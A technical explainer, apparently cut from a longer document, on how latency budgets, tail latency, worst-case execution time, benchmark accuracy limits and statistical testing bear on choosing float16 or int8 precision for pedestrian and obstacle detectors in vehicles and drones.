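No, because a system has to meet its deadline for every image, and a network with a low average latency can still miss it many times a minute. The deadline depends on how fast the vehicle is moving, how hard it can brake and how far away the detector finds an obstacle. Making a network faster adds little safety once it reliably meets the deadline.

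### From stopping distance to a time budget

A car keeps moving at full speed until its brakes take effect, and then needs more road to stop. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, write the total distance as

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*) + *vL*

where *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration and *L* the latency from the camera to the brakes. At 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), a latency of 200 milliseconds adds 5.4 metres.

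If the detector first finds an obstacle at distance *D*, the longest latency that still lets the car stop in time is

*L* = (*D* − *v*² / (2*a*)) / *v*

Suppose the detector finds a stationary car 70 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the vehicle at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. Braking takes 51.3 metres, and the vehicle covers the other 18.7 metres in 0.70 seconds. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, braking alone would take 90 metres, so no network would be fast enough to stop the vehicle in time.

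If the camera takes 40 milliseconds to deliver an image and the brakes take 250 to build up pressure, 410 milliseconds of the 0.70 seconds remain for the network and the tracker. A tracker links detections from one image to the next, and many trackers report an object only after several detections, to filter out false ones. If this tracker waits for three, and the obstacle comes into range just after the camera has taken an image, the system has to wait for the next image and then process three. That takes four times the detector's latency, so the detector must finish each image in about 100 milliseconds. Cutting the detector's latency by 10 milliseconds would save 40 milliseconds in total, or 1.1 metres of travel.

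### When another 10 milliseconds stop mattering

The saving shrinks once the detector is faster than the camera. At 30 images per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. A detector that takes 20 milliseconds instead of 30 still has to wait for the next image, so the system reports the obstacle only 10 milliseconds sooner, which saves 27 centimetres of travel.

Those 27 centimetres matter only if the car would otherwise narrowly fail to stop in time. A car that is 27 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop hits the obstacle at about 7 km/h, while one that is 5.4 metres short hits it at about 31 km/h.

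A loss of detection range can easily cancel the time saved by quantization. A vehicle travelling at 60 mph covers one metre in 37 milliseconds, so if an int8 network runs 10 milliseconds faster but detects a pedestrian at 69 metres instead of 70, the system has less time to respond than before.

Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, calculated a similar budget for a drone that uses cameras to avoid other aircraft. Its detector can reliably find a small drone at 287 metres and a larger winged one at 525 metres. At closing speeds of 20 and 40 metres per second respectively, that leaves 14.4 and 13.1 seconds before a collision. The detector processes eight images per second, so a saving of 10 milliseconds is negligible. Better detection would help far more than a faster network, because in simulation the drone came dangerously close to 10% of the aircraft above the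 horizon and 91% of those below it, where they are harder to see.

In *NEUROSYMLAND*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that finds landing sites for drones in 1,043 milliseconds per image, which they consider fast enough. Running its int8 network and processing the output takes 424 milliseconds. Working out how the regions in the image relate to each other takes another 557 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72, so saving 10 milliseconds in the network would make no noticeable difference.

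A system can fail abruptly as delays grow. Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a network that steers a car directly in CARLA, a driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds, collisions became much more frequent, and at 200 milliseconds the car completed at most 8% of its routes. Each setting had only 12 runs. At delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the network also issued commands less often, so the results reflect both the delay and the lower update rate.

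A controller that keeps updating its commands between camera results can tolerate a low rate of those results. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a simulated car that held each command until the next result drove very badly at five results per second. When a control step of less than half a millisecond updated the commands between results, the low rate hardly changed the car's driving score. Perception took about 16 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond budget, so a faster network was unnecessary.

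Some warnings are delayed by more than the added latency. *LAVQA* (2025) describes a system in which a person helps a self-driving car make decisions. In a right turn, the system recognised a high risk of collision 0.29 seconds late when latency was 100 milliseconds and 0.75 seconds late when it was 200. At 300 milliseconds or more, it did not recognise the high risk before the crash.

### How many images per second a traffic scene requires

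The required frame rate depends on the traffic as well as the speed. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, calculate it for each nearby vehicle:

1. Start with a latency of one second.
2. Add the extra time the tracker needs, at this latency, to confirm the vehicle in five images.
3. Calculate how far the car travels during this reaction time and while braking hard.
4. If that is more than 90% of the available gap, or the car would still be too fast compared with the other vehicle, shorten the latency by 33 milliseconds and try again.

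The longest latency that passes the test gives the minimum rate at which images must be processed. At a latency of 167 milliseconds, or six images per second, the reaction time is 0.83 seconds because the tracker needs several images. At 40 mph, the car travels 15 metres in that time.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran NVIDIA's driving software in a simulator at fixed rates from 1 to 30 images per second. Five of the nine scenes show the range of results.

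| Scene | Speed, mph | Lowest rate without a collision | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane, revealing an obstacle | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| The same, at higher speed | 40 | 6 | 11.7 |
| Car cuts in close ahead | 60 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Car cuts in further ahead | 70 | below 1 | 7.3 |
| Car 50 metres ahead brakes suddenly | 70 | below 1 | 8 |

The estimates were never too low in these scenes. At the most demanding moment, the three cameras studied together needed 32 images per second, 36% of the 90 available. The ten images per second that the SMIRK braking system requires would have prevented a collision in all nine scenes. However, for some combinations of high speed and short gap, no frame rate is high enough to prevent a collision.

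Hsiao and colleagues leave uncertain perception and undetected objects for future work, so their frame rates are too low for a detector that often misses objects. Each missed detection delays detection by 167 milliseconds at six images per second, compared with 33 milliseconds at 30 images per second. Their formula also counts only the confirmation time beyond what the current frame rate already requires, which is too optimistic when a pedestrian has just stepped into view.

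### Tail latency

Suppose one detector takes 20 milliseconds in 98% of runs and 120 in the other 2%, while another always takes 30. The first has the lower average, at 22 milliseconds. But at 30 images per second, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds for each, the first detector misses 36 deadlines a minute, while the second misses none.

Engineers look at tail latency, often the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of runs exceed. At 30 images per second, the slowest 1% amounts to 18 runs a minute, and the slowest 0.1% to about 108 an hour.

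In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) tested the image classifier MobileNetV2 on a Jetson Orin Nano against a 100-millisecond deadline while other programs kept the CPU busy. The combined load also included memory use, wireless connections and writing to disk.

| Version and load | Mean, ms | 99th percentile, ms |
|---|---|---|
| float16 on the GPU, no load | 10.6 | 10.9 |
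| float16 on the GPU, combined load | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| float32 on the CPU, no load | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| float32 on the CPU, 25% CPU load | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| float32 on the CPU, 75% CPU load | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| float32 on the CPU, combined load | 104.0 | 165.1 |

At 25% load, the CPU version's mean latency was a third of the deadline, but its slowest runs missed the deadline. The load did not change the network's outputs, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The GPU version's steady latency is not evidence that float16 is more predictable than float32, because the two versions also differed in processor and software.

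Measuring the tail of the latency distribution takes many runs. *RAMS* (2026), a system that switches to a smaller detector when a Jetson Orin is busy, had average latencies of 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds under heavy load and 99th percentiles of 4.5 to 6.1 milliseconds. Each 99th percentile came from 200 runs, so it depends on the two or three slowest. A tester needs about 3,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one latency in the slowest 0.1%.

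Late runs also tend to cluster. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, found that after one missed deadline, the probability of missing the next was as high as 0.74, compared with 0.001 if misses had been independent, and that the longest series was 16 misses in a row. A tracker can usually compensate for one late result, but 16 in a row at 30 images per second would leave a car without a timely result for about half a second, in which it would travel 14 metres at 60 mph.

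### Why the running time varies

Some detectors take longer when more objects are in view. With *n* boxes above the confidence threshold, non-maximum suppression may have to compare every pair, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. Engineers who lower the threshold to recover pedestrians that the detector misses after int8 conversion also increase the worst-case latency. A detection head that doesn't need non-maximum suppression avoids these comparisons.

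Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, measured such differences on a Jetson AGX Xavier, with all networks in float32 and the clocks fixed.

| Network | Mean, ms | Slowest minus fastest run, ms |
|---|---|---|
| SSD MobileNetV2, detector | 144 | 70 |
| YOLOv3, detector | 173 | 57 |
| Faster R-CNN, detector | 413 | 128 |
| LaneNet, lane detector | 82 | 282 |

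Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then examines them. The correlation between its post-processing time and the number of detected objects was 0.98. For YOLOv3, which always evaluates the same number of candidates, the correlation was 0.43.

Faster R-CNN's latency fell slightly when Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, from 321 milliseconds without rain to 309 in the heaviest rain. The detector proposed fewer objects, so it had less to process. A shorter latency in bad weather can therefore mean that the detector is finding fewer objects.

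Latency can vary more when other programs compete for the processor. When a second network ran alongside YOLOv3, the standard deviation of YOLOv3's latency rose from 2% of the mean to about 15%. Giving YOLOv3 the highest CPU priority hardly helped, and Liu and colleagues point out that a task already running on the GPU cannot be interrupted.

Kang saw a similar effect when a vision network ran ten times a second on the same GPU as a language model. The language model's median time per token (a word or part of one) barely changed, but 31% of the tokens took 42 to 43 milliseconds, and 32% missed a 28-millisecond deadline. Swami found no delay with up to four other networks on the GPU. The networks and workloads differed, so engineers have to test the combination they will deploy.

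Even programs on different processors can slow each other down if they share memory. *Ripple* (2026) reports tests on NVIDIA's GB10, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The CPU read about 150 gigabytes per second while the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's 24-megabyte cache, a small, fast memory, but only about 85 when the GPU also had to use the main memory. Lower precision might reduce this interference, because weights too large for the cache in float16 may fit in int8.

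Clock speeds change too, often to save energy. Kang tested a program that picks the lowest GPU clock at which MobileNetV2 should still meet its deadline. The program based its predictions on measurements made with the memory at 3,199 MHz, as in the 25-watt mode of a Jetson Orin NX. When Kang ran the memory at 2,133 MHz, as in the 15-watt mode, the program chose GPU clocks that were slightly too low, and MobileNetV2 missed 25% to 28% of its deadlines, which ranged from 4.6 to 5.0 milliseconds. With two new measurements at the correct memory clock, it missed less than 1%.

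With all clocks fixed, the 99.99th-percentile latency was at most 10% above the median. Fixing the clocks is therefore a simple way to shorten the latency tail, although it uses more energy.

A chip that gets too hot can slow itself down even when its clocks are fixed. Neither Kang nor Swami saw this happen, but a computer behind a windscreen in summer may get much hotter than their boards did.

### Worst-case execution time and predictable code

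The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest a program can take on a given chip, for any input and any state of the chip. Measurements alone cannot establish it, because the slowest case may not occur during testing.

Reserving enough time for the slowest measured run can also be wasteful. LaneNet took up to 340 milliseconds, but less than 160 in over 95% of runs. A scheduler that always reserved 340 milliseconds would usually leave more than 180 milliseconds unused.

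Analysis software can instead calculate an upper limit on execution time from the compiled program and a model of the processor. The model has to cover everything that affects timing, including caches and memory access, and GPU makers rarely publish enough detail to build one. According to *DARIS* (2025), GPU scheduling based on worst-case execution time often either reduces throughput or relies on overly pessimistic limits.

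Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, explain that certified aircraft software must have a worst-case execution time (WCET) that engineers can assess. Engineers therefore have to set the processor, the memory and the order of operations in advance, whereas ordinary software for running networks often sets some of these while it runs.

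ACETONE, a tool from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, turns a trained network into plain C code that meets these conditions. Another program, OTAWA, then calculates a WCET limit for each layer. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) extends ACETONE from one CPU core to several. Using four cores reduced the limit for a small image classifier by 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. The gain was small because two convolutions account for 83% of the total and ACETONE does not split a layer between cores. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the limit fell by 46%.

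Their limit does not yet guarantee that deadlines are met on a real aircraft computer. OTAWA does not support the chip they took measurements on, so they calculated the limit for a different processor. They also add a safety margin for interference between cores instead of analysing it. They write that they chose CPUs because aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

Integer arithmetic can make timing analysis easier. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a small self-driving race car whose controller had to respond every 100 milliseconds. Floating-point calculations took an unpredictable amount of time on its processor, so the researchers could not guarantee the deadline without a special library. On such a processor, int8 might be worth choosing even if it were no faster than floating point on average.

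### Scoring a detector against a world that has moved on

While a detector processes an image, the objects in it keep moving. Suppose a pedestrian 40 pixels wide crosses the image at 70 pixels per second. A box that was perfect when the camera took the image has an IoU of 0.70 after 100 milliseconds and 0.31 after 300, which is too low to count as correct at a threshold of 0.5. A delay of 33 milliseconds lowers the IoU about as much as a rounding error of 2 pixels.

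In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) combined delay and error in one score. At every new video frame, they compared the detector's latest finished result with the objects' positions at that moment. They tested detectors on city driving videos at 30 frames per second, using a desktop graphics card.

| Detector | Time per image, ms | Streaming mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Large and accurate | 700 | 6.2 |
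| Fast, with very small images | 31 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 57 | 12.0 |
| Medium, with scheduling | 57 | 13.0 |
| Medium, with scheduling and forecasting | 57 | 16.7 |
| Medium with larger images, scheduling and forecasting | 93 | 17.8 |

The large detector had an mAP of 38.0 when latency was ignored. Each result was already 0.7 seconds old when it appeared, and up to 1.4 seconds old by the time the next one replaced it. The fastest detector scored no better because it missed almost all small and medium-sized objects.

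With scheduling, the detector sometimes waits for a new image instead of starting on one that will soon be outdated. Forecasting estimates where each object has moved since the camera took the image. Because this compensates for part of the delay, a slower and more accurate detector became the best choice.

If a detector always finishes before the next image arrives, making it faster doesn't change its streaming score. At 30 images per second, a result that takes 10 milliseconds and one that takes 30 are both compared with the same next frame. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) uses this regularity to train a detector that predicts the next frame directly. *DaDe* (2022) warns that such a detector can fail badly if processing takes longer than planned, because it can predict only one frame ahead. *MTD* (2023) estimates the current delay and uses it to choose how far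 ahead to predict.

The best balance between speed and accuracy can also change along a route. Weng and Yun found that a driving network ran more red lights when given smaller images but left its lane about as often. When the network switched to larger images near traffic lights, which lengthened the delay there, violations fell from 42 to 15. The test assumed that the car knew where the lights were.

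When Rey and colleagues ran YOLOv8s on a Jetson Orin Nano, int8 was 2 milliseconds faster than float16. This would not affect the streaming score, because both versions were fast enough on average for 30 images per second. Int8 could still be the better choice if float16 often took longer than 33 milliseconds and int8 did not, but average speeds don't show whether this happened.

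## How is an acceptable precision chosen?

A precision is acceptable if the converted network meets every accuracy and timing requirement on the chip that will run it. If several formats meet them all, engineers should normally choose the one that changes the network least, because speed beyond the requirement adds little to safety.

An accuracy limit can be relative or absolute. A relative limit is based on the original network's performance, for example that the converted network must keep at least 99% of the original's float32 score. An absolute limit applies to the converted network alone, for example that it must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. A braking system needs absolute limits, since even a perfect conversion preserves the original network's mistakes.

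### Relative limits in MLPerf

Manufacturers use a set of public tests called MLPerf to compare the speed of AI hardware. The rules set a minimum accuracy, because otherwise a manufacturer could get a faster result by using a number format so coarse that the network no longer works.

For version 6.0 of the general tests, MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind MLPerf, chose the detector YOLO11l, which has an mAP of 53.4 on COCO. By default, a converted version has to reach 95% of this score, or 50.7, a level MLCommons describes as suitable for aggressive quantization. A stricter level, which it describes as the standard for mission-critical uses, requires 99%, or 52.9. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, the previous detector, RetinaNet, had to reach 99% in version 4.0.

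The int8 versions of YOLO12 that Karimov and colleagues tested kept 82% to 95% of the float32 scores, so even the best would have been borderline at the lower level. Every float16 version would have passed the higher one.

Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, describe a separate set of tests for car computers, with stricter limits.

| Network | Task | Minimum share of the float32 score | Fixed rate, inputs per second |
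|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | finding objects in an image | 99.9% | 15 |
| DeepLabv3+ | labelling every pixel | 99.9% | 15 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | finding objects in 3D with six cameras | 99% | 12 |

Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive Benchmarks*, a converted version of the SSD detector may lose only 0.07 points, or about 0.1%, from the original mAP of 71.79. Companies may use post-training quantization, but in the main comparison they may not use quantization-aware training unless everyone gets the same retrained network. Car makers have more freedom, and Shojaei and colleagues expect them to retrain networks for lower precision.

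The timing result is the 99.9th-percentile latency. In one test, the computer receives each input as soon as it finishes the last, and in the other, inputs arrive at the fixed rate in the table. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists 6,636 inputs for the first test and 100,000 for the fixed-rate test. About 100 inputs exceed the 99.9th percentile in the longer test but only six or seven in the shorter one, so a few unusually slow inputs affect the shorter test more. Shojaei and colleagues chose this percentile as a compromise, because a stricter one would need many more inputs.

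The accuracy limits partly reflect what companies can achieve. For an earlier automotive test, MLCommons chose 99.9% because automotive systems are safety-critical. Shojaei and colleagues lowered the limit to 99% for BEVFormer because published low-precision versions had reached between 99% and 99.9%. Setting the limit this way is sensible for comparing hardware, but meeting it does not show that a car with such a network is safe.

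Even a 99.9% threshold may be hard to meet in int8. To justify the threshold, Shojaei and colleagues cite Krishnamoorthi's work on image classifiers, in which int8 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-v1-50 from 75.2% to 75.1%. Going by these rounded figures, the network kept 99.87% of its original accuracy and would have narrowly failed. The first round of MLPerf Automotive, in July 2025, provided little evidence on whether int8 can meet the threshold, since seven of the nine results used the original float32 networks.

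### Absolute limits in the SMIRK braking system

Borg and colleagues set limits on missed pedestrians and ghost braking for the SMIRK braking system, but they did not derive the numbers from their hazard analysis. They took the 93% in the next table from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety arguments for machine learning, and drew on earlier studies of pedestrian detection for other limits.

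They then tested the whole system in a simulator. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car. These results support the limits for the simulated road, but a carmaker would have to justify the limits again for real roads.

The table compares some of the limits with the results on images not used in development. SMIRK also has a "safety cage", a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training images.

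| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The safety cage removed most of them but also rejected some real pedestrians.

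With the safety cage, SMIRK also fails the written requirement for five-image sequences, which allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences. Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3% and counted it as a pass. If a limit changes between the requirements and the test report, a reader cannot tell which one applies.

The overall miss rate also does not show that SMIRK performed worse at the edge of the image, where it missed 22% of pedestrians, who were entering or leaving the camera's view.

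SMIRK took a median of 22.0 milliseconds per image and at most 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds its timing requirement allowed. Converting the detector to int8 would therefore not have made SMIRK safer on this computer. The detector's weights were probably already in float16, because its file is about 14 megabytes for 7.5 million weights, or roughly two bytes each.

### Passing one limit and failing the other

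An exact copy of SMIRK's detector would keep 100% of the original score and meet any relative limit, but without the safety cage it would still produce twice as many false positives as the absolute limit allows.

A quantized detector can also fail a limit on relative accuracy while still meeting its required miss rate. Suppose int8 conversion raised the detector's miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 2%. The detector would keep only 98.2% of its original recall and fail a 99% limit, but its miss rate would still be far below the 7% that SMIRK allows.

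Relative limits can also favour the worse of two networks. If quantization lowers one detector's mAP from 60 to 56 and leaves another's at 50, only the weaker detector passes a limit that requires keeping 95% of the original mAP.

A relative limit is still useful as a warning, because a network that loses 10% of its score in float16 probably has a conversion fault, even if it meets the absolute limits on the test images.

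### The order of decisions

Engineers can choose a precision in the following order:

1. **Fix the requirements.** They include the deadline, which depends on the vehicle's speed and braking distance, the highest acceptable rates of misses and false positives, and separate limits for critical groups such as children.
2. **Discard unsuitable hardware.** A chip needs enough memory and has to support the network's operations in at least one usable number format. It also has to be fast enough within the available power.
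3. **Test the float32 network.** If it is not accurate enough, conversion is unlikely to help. If it meets every requirement on the chosen chip, there may be no reason to convert it.
4. **Try float16, if the chip supports it.** It usually costs almost no accuracy, and on one desktop graphics card YOLO12 was both faster and more accurate in float16 than in int8.
5. **Try int8** if float16 is too slow or uses too much energy, or if the chip works only in integers. Its speed needs measuring as well, because int8 is sometimes no faster.
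6. **Check critical classes and conditions separately,** at several confidence thresholds.
7. **Reset the confidence threshold** and repeat the check.
8. **Repair sensitive layers,** for example by leaving them in float16 or retraining with the rounding included.
9. **Otherwise, change the network or the chip.** A smaller network in float16 may be better than a large one in int8. Smaller input images also save time, though they make distant pedestrians harder to detect.

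Sometimes the choice of hardware determines the precision. Ahsani and Khalaj wanted their driver-monitoring system to run on a Raspberry Pi 5 and an Edge TPU, so they considered only networks that worked in int8 on both. They also tried image sizes from 192 to 640 pixels and chose 320. This is reasonable for cheap boards, but they do not report how accurate the network was before and after conversion, so a reader cannot tell how int8 affected accuracy.

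If no combination meets the requirements, the vehicle can drive more slowly to allow more time for detection. Relaxing a limit just because the network failed it would defeat the purpose of setting one.

### Resetting the confidence threshold

Conversion can shift a detector's confidences, so the old threshold may no longer give the intended balance between misses and false positives. Suppose a detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians and produce false positives at a rate of at most 0.10% per image:

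| Version | Threshold | Missed pedestrians | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.45 | 5.0% | 0.10% |
| int8, old threshold | 0.45 | 7.5% | 0.06% |
| int8, new threshold | 0.41 | 5.5% | 0.10% |

With the old threshold, the int8 detector misses too many pedestrians. Lowering the threshold to 0.41 brings it within both limits. At the same false-positive rate, int8 lowers recall by only half a point, and the other two points of lost recall came from the shift in confidences. If the int8 detector had already reached the limit of 0.10% false positives at the old threshold, lowering the threshold would have exceeded that limit, and the network would have needed a repair.

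Borg and colleagues chose SMIRK's threshold in a similar way. They ran the detector on 27,843 validation images and picked the threshold, 0.448, that gave a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An engineer can repeat this with the int8 network after conversion.

The threshold needs some margin. A rate of 0.1% in 27,843 images means about 28 false positives, and chance alone could make that 20 or 40 in another set of the same size. With the threshold of 0.448, SMIRK's detector had false-positive rates of 0.42% and 0.21% on two sets of images containing shapes and people it had not seen during development, such as cones and children. Engineers should therefore set the threshold on validation images and check it on separate test images.

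An int8 detector may also have fewer useful thresholds to choose from. If its raw scores have a step of 0.094, neighbouring confidences near 0.5 are about 0.023 apart. Lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.44 may then change nothing, while lowering it slightly further lets through a group of boxes at once.

The software that uses the detections can increase the effect of a small shift in confidence. Ahsani and Khalaj's system raises an alert only if the confidence stays at or above 0.75 for about a second, or roughly 20 consecutive images. If each image of a distracted driver independently has a 99% chance of passing this test, all 20 pass in 82% of cases. If int8 lowers that chance to 97%, all 20 pass in only 54% of cases. Confidences in neighbouring images are not independent, so the actual effect may be smaller, but testing single images would not measure it.

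### A worked example with three road-user detectors

Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, compared a large detector, YOLOv8-L (43.7 million weights), with two small ones, both YOLOv8-S (11.2 million weights). They trained all three on 70,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of road scenes with ten categories of object, and tested them on another 10,000.

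Karjol and Hanna trained one of the small detectors in the ordinary way and the other by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher's outputs contain more information than the correct labels, because they also indicate which wrong answers are nearly right. If the teacher gives an object raw scores of 5 for "rider", 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car", for example, softmax turns these into 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. Karjol and Hanna first divided the scores by a "temperature" of 10, which here gives 42.6%, 31.6% and 25.8%. This makes it easier for the student to learn that a rider looks more like a pedestrian than like a car.

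The distilled detector's training minimised this sum:

0.5 × error against the correct labels + 0.3 × difference from the teacher's outputs + 0.02 × difference from the teacher's internal activations

Karjol and Hanna then converted all three detectors to int8 in TensorRT, using 1,024 calibration images. The table shows the float32 result before each arrow and the int8 result after it.

| Detector | mAP@0.5 | Precision, % | Recall, % | Images per second in int8 |
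|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 59.5 → 45.6 | 71.8 → 54.6 | 55.4 → 41.6 | 196 |
| Small, ordinary training | 53.3 → 50.2 | 63.3 → 65.3 | 48.0 → 42.1 | 497 |
| Small, distilled | 53.2 → 50.2 | 71.6 → 74.8 | 48.3 → 42.3 | 464 |

The large detector was about 6 points ahead of the small ones in float32 but 4.6 points behind them in int8. An engineer who picked the best float32 detector and then converted it would have got the worst int8 detector. Engineers who need int8 should therefore convert several candidates before choosing one.

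In Karjol and Hanna's results, knowledge distillation made practically no difference to how much the small detector lost in int8. The ordinary version lost 3.1 points and the distilled one 3.0. These results contradict their conclusion that accurate detection on small devices requires distillation.

Karjol and Hanna attribute the large detector's failure to a wider spread of weights in large networks, but they did not measure the spread. Size alone is a doubtful explanation, because the smallest network lost the most accuracy in the YOLO12 tests. The same large YOLOv8 network lost 7.5 points of mAP when Gherasim and García Sánchez converted it for their tablet, compared with 13.9 points of mAP@0.5 in Karjol and Hanna's test. Poor calibration or a few sensitive layers could also explain the drop. An engineer might be able to repair either, but Karjol and Hanna report no attempt to do so.

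They did not need int8 for speed either. They tested on an RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card, where even the large detector processed 196 images per second, more than six times the 30 they count as real time. They give no speeds for float32 or float16. On an older desktop card, the largest YOLO12 network processed about 55 images per second in float16, so the large YOLOv8 detector would almost certainly be fast enough in float16 on the RTX 5070.

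Karjol and Hanna list float16 among the formats they evaluated but report no results for it. Other detectors have lost almost no accuracy in float16. If this also holds here, the large detector would score about 59 in float16 and be the best choice on this card. If that version were too slow on a car's chip, the small detector in float16 would score about 53, 3 points more than any int8 version. Int8 would be necessary only if the chip did not support float16 or ran the small detector too slowly in it. Karjol and Hanna leave tests on automotive hardware for future work.

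The timings also show how much measurements can vary. The two small detectors have the same structure and number of weights, so they should run equally fast, yet one was 7% faster than the other.

Converting the distilled detector to int8 raised its precision from 71.6% to 74.8% but lowered its recall from 48.3% to 42.3%. Raising the confidence threshold has the same effect, so conversion may have lowered the confidence scores. Karjol and Hanna do not state the threshold they used. A shift in confidence cannot explain the whole loss, because mAP@0.5, which covers all thresholds, also fell. Karjol and Hanna emphasise the smaller share of false alarms, but the int8 detector missed about 58% of objects instead of 52%, which is a serious drawback in a system meant to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

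The distilled detector was much more precise than the ordinary small one at almost the same recall, yet their mAP@0.5 was practically identical. This is surprising, since a detector with higher precision at every level of recall would also have a higher mAP@0.5. A single rare category could explain the difference in precision. If precision is an average over the ten categories, a rise from 0% to 100% in one of them adds 10 points. Some test software counts precision as 100% for a category in which the detector found nothing. Results for each category would resolve this, but the paper gives precision only as an average.

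Karjol and Hanna report separate scores for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only in float32. The large detector's mAP@0.5 for pedestrians was 68.5, compared with 61.3 for both small detectors. Without the int8 scores, nobody can carry out step 6 and check whether conversion made the detectors less accurate for the people the system is supposed to protect.

### How many test cases a claim needs

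Suppose the float32 detector finds 3,000 pedestrians in a test set, and the int8 version finds all of them too. This does not prove that int8 never causes a new miss. If the true rate of new misses were *p*, the probability of seeing none among *n* independent pedestrians would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *n* = 3,000, the probability of no new misses is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one new miss. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that int8 misses at most about one in 1,000 of the pedestrians that float32 finds. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

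The limit rises if the tester does see new misses:

| New misses among 3,000 pedestrians | Upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.56% |

Small groups need to be counted separately. If only 50 of the 3,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the int8 model misses none of them, the upper limit for wheelchair users is still 5.8%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 wheelchair users with no new misses.

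The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but 100 video frames of the same person are nearly the same case repeated 100 times. The 202,712 images of pedestrians in SMIRK's final test set come from 1,848 simulated scenarios with only three human figures. Using the number of images as *n* would greatly exaggerate how much the test proves, so counting separate people or scenes is safer.

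### Paired tests and non-inferiority

The int8 and float32 versions usually each find some pedestrians that the other misses. A paired test runs both versions on the same pedestrians and counts only those for whom the result changed. If conversion had no overall effect on recall, each change would be equally likely to be a detection gained or lost.

Suppose the test set contains 3,000 pedestrians, and int8 misses 40 that float32 found but finds 20 that float32 missed. Recall has fallen by 20/3,000, or 0.67 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good at finding pedestrians, each of these 60 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least 40 going against int8 would be only 0.7%. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. If the tester had used a different set of 3,000 pedestrians for each version, the random error of the comparison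 would have been more than twice as large, and a fall of 0.67 points could plausibly have been due to chance.

A non-significant result in a paired test does not mean that the two versions are equally good. With 300 pedestrians, four new misses and two new detections would also lower recall by 0.67 points. The chance of four or more heads in six coin tosses is 34%, so the tester would find no significant difference, but only because the test was too small.

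A non-inferiority test asks instead whether the int8 version is worse by less than an agreed amount. Engineers set this amount, the non-inferiority margin, before the test. They then calculate an upper limit for the true fall in recall and accept the int8 version only if the limit is below the margin. With *b* new misses and *c* new detections among *n* pedestrians, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly

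(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With a margin of 1 point, the same observed fall in recall can lead to different decisions:

| Pedestrians | New misses | New detections | Fall in recall, points | Upper limit, points | Accept int8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | no |
| 3,000 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.1 | no |
| 6,000 | 80 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.97 | yes |

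In the largest test, int8 is clearly worse than float32, but the loss is small enough to accept.

The margin must be small enough to keep the int8 version within the absolute limit. If the float32 version misses 5% of pedestrians and the system may miss at most 7%, the margin must be less than 2 points, because the 5% is an estimate. Engineers can also test the int8 version directly against the 7% limit. If it misses 6% of 3,000 pedestrians, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 6.7%, so it passes. With the same miss rate on 1,000 pedestrians, the upper confidence limit is about 7.2%, and they need more test cases before they can accept it.

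## What shows that the converted network keeps the properties that were verified?

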